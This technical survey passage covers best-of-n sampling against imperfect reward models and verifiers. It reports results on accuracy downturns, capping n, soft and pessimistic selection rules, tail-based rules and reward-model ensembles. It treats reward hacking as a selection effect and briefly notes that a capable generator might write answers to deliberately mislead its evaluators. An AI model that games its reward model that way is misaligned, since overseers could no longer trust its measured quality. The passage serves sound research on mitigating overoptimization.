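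Accuracy turned down clearly when Gui and colleagues hid the MATH questions from the reward model Tulu-3 8B. The best n fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy then dropped by 6.0 points by n = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8), even though the answers were the same in both conditions. Hiding the question also changed the input format, because the reward model received the answer as if the user had written it. When they kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the best n was 96 and the drop was too small to count as a downturn. The unusual format may therefore have caused much of the failure, and a developer who measures the curve with one input format shouldn't assume that it holds for another.

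### Six failures, all in code

The public collection PPE holds 32 answers per prompt from four language models of 2024, with about 510 prompts for each of five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming). Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

Gui and colleagues compared, for each pairing, the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average of all 32. The top four did worse than average in six pairings, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

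| Reward model | Correct answer outranks incorrect one | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

With four of the six reward models, a single draw did better than any larger n up to 32. These four, which include the largest reward model in the collection, ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one less than half the time, so even a second draw made results worse. Only Eurus showed a rise followed by a fall that met the test for a downturn.

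The generator mattered as much as the reward model, though the average curve for Eurus does not show the difference between generators. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus ranked highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average, and the later drop was 1.1 points. Among programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and the later drop was 17.8 points.

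Incorrect programs near the top of the rankings were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often included documentation, but they less often contained examples or tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that the reward models were responding to these features. Every pairing used the same answers, so the six failures aren't six independent pieces of evidence about programming.

### Capping n

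The same measurement can set a limit on n. Gui and colleagues split each pairing's prompts in half. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half, they picked whichever of eight sizes between 1 and 32 worked best there and tested it on the other half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

On the six failing pairings, the cap raised accuracy on the untouched halves by an average of 9.2 points compared with always taking the best of 32. The average gain over all 65 pairings was 0.85 points (interval 0.2 to 1.7). The six failing pairings account for all of this gain, so caps on the others had no net effect. For four of the six, the best n was 1, so most of the benefit came from not using a harmful reward model.

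An ordinary accuracy test, the share of pairs ranked correctly, would have found nearly all of these cases. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it didn't, this test assigned the first a higher risk 97% of the time. The comparison of the top four answers did so 98% of the time, a difference well within the noise. The two measures can give different results, as they did in the simulations where the proxy was noisiest on bad outputs, but in this collection the reward models with bad tails also ranked answers poorly.

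### Agents, robots and trained verifiers

Measurements on agents use smaller pools because each draw is a whole attempt at a task, which may take many steps. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) reuses stored attempts, drawing between 1 and 10 for each of 14 tasks. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time. The verifier marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the system returned one of the passing attempts at random. The paper concludes that extra attempts help only if the verifier can tell real successes from plausible failures.

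When a verifier can only pass or fail each attempt, its error rates limit the success rate of best-of-n selection. Suppose it passes 90% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones. If 22.9% of attempts succeed, 47% of those that pass are real successes, and drawing more attempts cannot raise the selected attempt's success rate above that.

Selection can keep improving with more draws if the verifier is better. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter language model used as a judge chose correct answers on MATH problems 53.0% of the time with 32 draws and 51.0% with 128. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.0% with a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts.

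On longer tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports results from using a trained verifier to choose among an agent's attempts. The verifier's choices scored 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, the score was 84.3%. The pools of attempts were fixed, so these results don't show whether more attempts would have helped or hurt.

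*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, using a verifier to score candidate actions for safety and progress on the task. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions the verifier had overrated. A robot that carries out an overrated action can break a safety constraint as well as fail the task.

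### What a measured curve can't show

The rank-weighted estimator has no weights for n above K, so every claim about larger pools is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues' formula did extend correctly from 1,000 draws to 60,000, but they tested only one family of models, and the curve was smooth. Gui and colleagues' theorem, described in the previous section, rules out any general guarantee that such extrapolations hold.

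A curve also can't reveal errors that its source of labels shares with the proxy. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and both the proxy and the gold model rate those answers above all others. The measured curve then rises over the whole range of n, even though 47% of the answers selected at n = 64 cite an invented source.

Gao and colleagues' setup measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want, which they name as its main limitation. Human labels have the same weakness, because people sometimes choose answers that only look right. Automatic checks are narrower but also imperfect. The MATH experiments compared final answers, so a correct number at the end of a wrong argument counted as a success.

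Gao and colleagues also assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. A generator that writes answers to please its evaluator can mislead both the proxy and the gold model, which would make the curve look better than it should.

Labels of a different kind can expose some of these failures. In the example of the invented sources, checking the citations in 100 answers straight from the generator would find about one answer with invented sources, while checking 100 winners at n = 64 would find about 47.

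## Choosing the number of draws and the selection rule

A developer who suspects that true value may start to fall as the number of draws grows can draw fewer outputs, choose less greedily among them, or improve the proxy. Only the first option changes which outputs can appear in the pool, since the other two affect only which one the system picks.

A developer who has measured the curve can fix n, as with the held-out cap of Gui and colleagues. The best n is usually below the peak, because each draw uses compute. In the earlier example with a worthless top 1%, true value peaks at 9 or 10 draws. If the compute for one draw is worth 0.01 of true value, the sixth draw is worthwhile because it adds 0.014, but the seventh is not because it adds less than 0.009, so the best n is 6.

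Guessing too low also takes less compute than guessing too high. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds and the gain peaks at 64 draws, a developer who takes 16 draws loses 6% of the maximum gain and one who takes 256 loses 4%, but the second uses 16 times as much compute.

### Deciding after seeing some scores

An adaptive rule sets n separately for each prompt. Suppose the best output so far has score quantile u. The best of N further draws stays below x with probability xᴺ, so the average improvement is the integral of 1 − xᴺ from u to 1:

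N/(N+1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N+1).

If the best output so far is at quantile u, one more draw raises that quantile by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If another draw is worthwhile only when this expected gain exceeds 0.00125, sampling stops once u reaches 0.95. This takes 20 draws on average, and the returned output has a mean quantile of 0.975. Best-of-n needs 39 draws to reach the same mean.

This rule returns a random output from the top 5%, so it is a quantilizer and makes no output more than 20 times as likely as it is under the generator. If the top 1% of outputs are worthless, the rule returns a worthless output 20% of the time, compared with 32% for the best of 39. But if draws use so few resources that the rule continues until u reaches 0.995, every output it returns is worthless. The rule compares the resources used by drawing with gains in the proxy score, so it doesn't account for a fall in true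 value.

Drawing one output at a time is slow, which matters when a user is waiting. Jacobson and colleagues propose drawing at most two batches. After the first, the system compares the expected improvement from a second batch with the compute and time it would take. If the first 20 draws reach a quantile of 0.93, another 20 raise it by 0.033 on average. If they reach 0.99, another 20 raise it by only 0.0009. If the first batch is slow, for example because the server is busy, the second will probably be slow too, so the system accepts a lower quantile.

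The system must estimate the quantile of its best score from a small batch, and the simplest estimate is too high. Jacobson and colleagues correct it with a regression fitted on other prompts, which requires many scored answers to those prompts but no true values. In simulations on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, the policy matched the average quantile of the best of 40 with 10.1% fewer draws. With exact quantiles it would have needed 25% fewer, or 48.75% fewer if it drew one output at a time.

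When the cost included waiting time, the saving depended on how that time grew with batch size. The saving was 28% of the combined cost in the most favourable setting, where waiting time carried a high weight and was proportional to batch size. It was practically zero when a large batch took no longer than a small one, because the system might as well draw everything at once.

An even simpler rule returns the first answer whose verifier score passes a threshold. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested it on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, against adaptive majority voting, which stops when one answer leads by a set number of votes. With about two draws per puzzle on average, the threshold rule was more accurate than adaptive majority voting was with any number of draws.

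Of the stopping rules described so far, only Yano and colleagues' looks for signs of a downturn.

### Softening the choice within the pool

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/λ) for an output with score s. A small λ makes it behave like ordinary best-of-n, while a very large λ makes it return a random draw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Khalaf and colleagues, studies this rule and proposes another, Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting.

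Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and takes the best of that many outputs. For a fixed pool size n, the winner's quantile is at most u with probability uⁿ. Averaging this over the random pool sizes gives u·e^(μ(u−1)), and the slope of that expression is the density ratio at quantile u:

(1 + μu)·e^(μ(u−1)).

Best-of-Poisson's output distribution is close to the one with the highest mean quantile for a given KL divergence from the generator, which weights each output's probability by e^(u/λ), where u is the output's quantile. At equal mean quantiles, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher.

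For large pools, the new rule changes little. With an average of 64 draws, its mean quantile is 0.9844, compared with 0.9846 for the best of 64. Its advantage is that the average number of draws can be any number from 1 up, such as 1.5, which helps when the proxy is so weak that even two draws are too many.

Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the setting at which true value peaks. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true values. For best-of-n it works as follows:

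1. Convert each proxy score to its quantile u among the answers to the same prompt.
2. Treat n as a continuous number, and write the slope of the expected true value as ∫ Q(u)·(1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du, where Q(u) is the average true value at quantile u.
3. Find the n at which the slope is zero, for example by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, and round to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above a quantile of about 1 − 1/n and negative below it. Raising n slightly therefore moves probability from outputs below that quantile to outputs above it, and the expected true value peaks where this shift no longer increases that value. In the example with the worthless top 1%, the slope is zero at n = 9.49, which rounds to 9. For soft best-of-n, the peak is where the selected outputs' proxy quantile and true value are uncorrelated.

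The paper goes too far in stating that true value has at most one turning point under these methods, whatever the bounded true value looks like. Suppose outputs are worth 1 between quantiles 0.5 and 0.9 and again above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then averages 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45 and rises to 0.99 at n = 5,000. A search for a zero slope could settle on the low first peak or even on the trough. By Gui and colleagues' theorem, the search is safe if Q itself turns only once.

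Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging with 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy equalled the true value except in the top few percent of scores, where a higher score meant a lower true value. When this top region was 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, in some cases with 25% label noise. Tuning n or λ recovered the peak in cases where true value rose and then fell. When true value tended to fall as the proxy score rose, across the whole range, the best setting was to return a random draw.

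These gains are measured against best-of-n at the same n, and that n may be far too large. When the top 1% is worthless and the pool is very large, the best λ applied to quantiles gives an average true value of 0.806, while plain best-of-9 gives 0.814. Gui and colleagues found much the same on real reward-model scores. Across their 65 pairings, a rank-based soft rule gained 0.68 points over the best of 32 and the cap gained 0.85, a difference within the noise.

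Softening the selection rule mainly helps when n is already fixed, or when tuning a larger n separately would take substantial resources. The pool stays the same, so the system still has to generate every draw, and it gives up some proxy score on every prompt to avoid errors on a few.

### Penalizing large density ratios

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any selection rule can do when the proxy's average error is known. Let ε be the proxy's root mean squared error over the generator's outputs, with scores and true values between 0 and 1. The *coverage coefficient*, C, measures how hard good outputs are to find. It is the ratio of the density of a distribution of good outputs to the generator's density, averaged over the good outputs. If the good outputs are the correct answers and have base probability p, C is 1/p.

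Huang and colleagues prove that the selected output's average true value can fall short of the good outputs' average by at most about

C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term falls as more good outputs enter the pool. The second comes from the limit on expected cost in an earlier section. Squared error is never negative, so selection can raise its average from ε² to at most nε², and the square root of that is ε√n.

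With C = 16 and ε = 0.002, both terms are 0.04 at n = 400. At n = 40,000 the first is almost zero, but the second is 0.4. Losses of that size can occur. The worst case for n draws is a class of outputs with base probability 1/n that the proxy overrates by ε√n. At n = 40,000, that is one answer in 40,000, overrated by 0.4. Such a class adds only 0.002 to the root mean squared error, so ordinary tests of the proxy would hardly detect it.

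The number of draws n is difficult to choose because it determines both how many good outputs the pool contains and how strongly selection favours high scores. Huang and colleagues separate these effects with InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that penalizes the χ² divergence from the generator instead of the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is half the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. The best distribution under this penalty drops outputs that score below a threshold t and weights the rest by (s − t)/β, where s is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

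The algorithm approximates this distribution with draws:

1. Draw n outputs and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the weights average 1 over the pool.
3. Go through n outputs in order and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (1 − t)/β. Return the first accepted output, or one extra draw if none is accepted.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.2. The threshold is 0.367, and the weights are 0, 0.17, 1.17 and 2.67. The target distribution returns the top answer 67% of the time and never returns the worst one.

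For a fixed β, the largest possible weight is at most 1 + 1/β, so with β = 0.2 no output becomes more than about six times likelier, however many outputs the system draws. Extra draws only make the approximation more exact. The pool may contain a rare failure, but the chance that the system returns it stops growing with n. An exponential weight on the raw scores protects much less, because its density ratio can be as large as e^(1/β).

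The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism replaces the two terms above with ε√C + βC + ε²/β, up to constants. With C = 16 and ε = 0.002, the best β is 0.0005 and the three terms add up to 0.024, compared with 0.08 for best-of-n at n = 400. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of ε√C, so a better rule could improve only the constant. Reaching the InferenceTimePessimism guarantee takes at least about 2,000 draws.

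They compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, using answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
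| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism turned a loss into roughly no change with the weakest reward model, and made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report the best β they tried but didn't tune n for best-of-n. They suspect the gap is small because these answers are either right or wrong. The average density ratio of correct answers then equals the largest one, and they prove that in that case best-of-n with a well-chosen n is near the limit.

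InferenceTimePessimism needs only draws and their scores, not the model's probabilities. But nobody knows ε or C in advance, so a developer has to tune β on prompts with known true values. The rule also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β that suits one reward model may not suit another.

### Reading the shape of the score tail

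Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between soft best-of-n and pessimism separately for each prompt. Their rule gives an output with score s the weight

(1 + (α − 1)·s/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this weight becomes the exponential e^(s/λ), and at α = 2 it is linear in s. The choice of α depends on how many answers score close to the maximum of 1. Hsu and colleagues measure this with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying tails. It takes the gap between 1 and each of the top K scores, compares each gap with that of the (K+1)th score, and averages the logarithms of the ratios.

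Suppose K is 4 and the top five scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90. Their gaps from 1 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10. The ratios of the last gap to the first four are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the estimate is the average of their natural logarithms, 1.26. For a prompt whose top scores are 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, the estimate is only 0.04. The rule sets α = 1 + e/(e + c), where e is the estimate and c is a constant. In the mathematics and multiple-choice tests, c was the median estimate over all prompts. If the median is 1.26, the first prompt gets α = 1.5 and the second gets 1.03.

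Hsu and colleagues call the first prompt heavy-tailed because many of its answers score near the ceiling, although no bounded score has a heavy tail in the usual sense. Their argument compares upper bounds on the loss from imperfect selection. When high scores are rare, the exponential weights pick them out better than linear weights do. When many answers score near the ceiling, the possible gain in score is small and errors in the proxy matter more.

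The next table applies several rules to the four answers from the pessimism example, with λ and β both set to 0.2.

| Rule | Picks 0.2 | Picks 0.4 | Picks 0.6 | Picks 0.9 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Soft best-of-n (α near 1) | 2% | 6% | 17% | 75% | 0.80 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 0% | 4% | 29% | 67% | 0.79 |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 27% | 46% | 0.66 |
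| Best-of-Tails, α = 2 | 14% | 21% | 28% | 38% | 0.62 |

Selection in the last row is much weaker than in Huang and colleagues' algorithm, although Hsu and colleagues treat α = 2 as the same method. The formula from Hsu and colleagues leaves out the threshold t, so poor answers keep a sizeable share.

The experiments compared the rules using three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with pools of up to 1,024 answers. As n grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n gained accuracy and then lost some of it. The pessimistic rule stopped improving early, which may be partly due to the missing threshold if the tests used the same formula. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and did not decline later. In some combinations it only matched the better of the other two.

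Best-of-Tails needs no true values to set α for a new prompt, but λ and K still need tuning, and its estimates are noisy for pools of fewer than 50 answers. A more basic doubt is whether the shape of the scores can show which high scores are wrong. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the case where a cap would help could be identified 98% of the time from the accuracy of the top four answers. The label-free spread of the top scores identified it only 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. That spread isn't the Hill estimate, so the result doesn't refute Best-of-Tails, but an audit with some true values looks safer than one without any.

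### Combining several reward models

All of these rules use the proxy's ranking and limit how far selection follows it. A developer can also improve the ranking by training several reward models and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining them: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models score answer A 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, and answer B 1.0, 1.6 and 4.0. Selecting by average score picks B, at 2.2 against 1.9, but selecting by lowest score picks A, at 1.8 against 1.0.

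These tests used the same kind of gold-model design as Gao and colleagues', with pools of up to 12,500 answers. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. True value showed no downturn when best-of-n selected by the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did turn down with the average score when the training labels had 25% noise.

The benefit of taking the lowest of several models' scores depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models overrates a random 1% of answers so much that it ranks them first. With a single model, the best of 64 is an overrated answer 47% of the time. With the lowest of three scores, an overrated answer ranks first only if all three models overrate it. If their mistakes are independent, all three overrate one answer in a million, and the best of 64 is such an answer 0.006% of the time. If they share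 half of their mistakes, all three overrate about 0.5% of answers, and this happens 27% of the time.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles in reinforcement learning and reranking. Models with different pretraining seeds made better ensembles than models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both kinds beat single models. But some kinds of reward hacking remained, because every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

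A full ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one shared network with three small output layers instead of three separate models. In reinforcement learning, this design reached a gold score similar to the full ensemble's after one pass through the training data, compared with three for the separate models. The paper didn't report the same comparison for best-of-n.

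*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several later designs. One gives each ensemble member its own small set of trainable weights, added to a shared model. In one comparison, this resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers did. Another design averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. Mixture-of-experts reward models send each answer to a few specialized parts of the network, which generally makes scoring slower.
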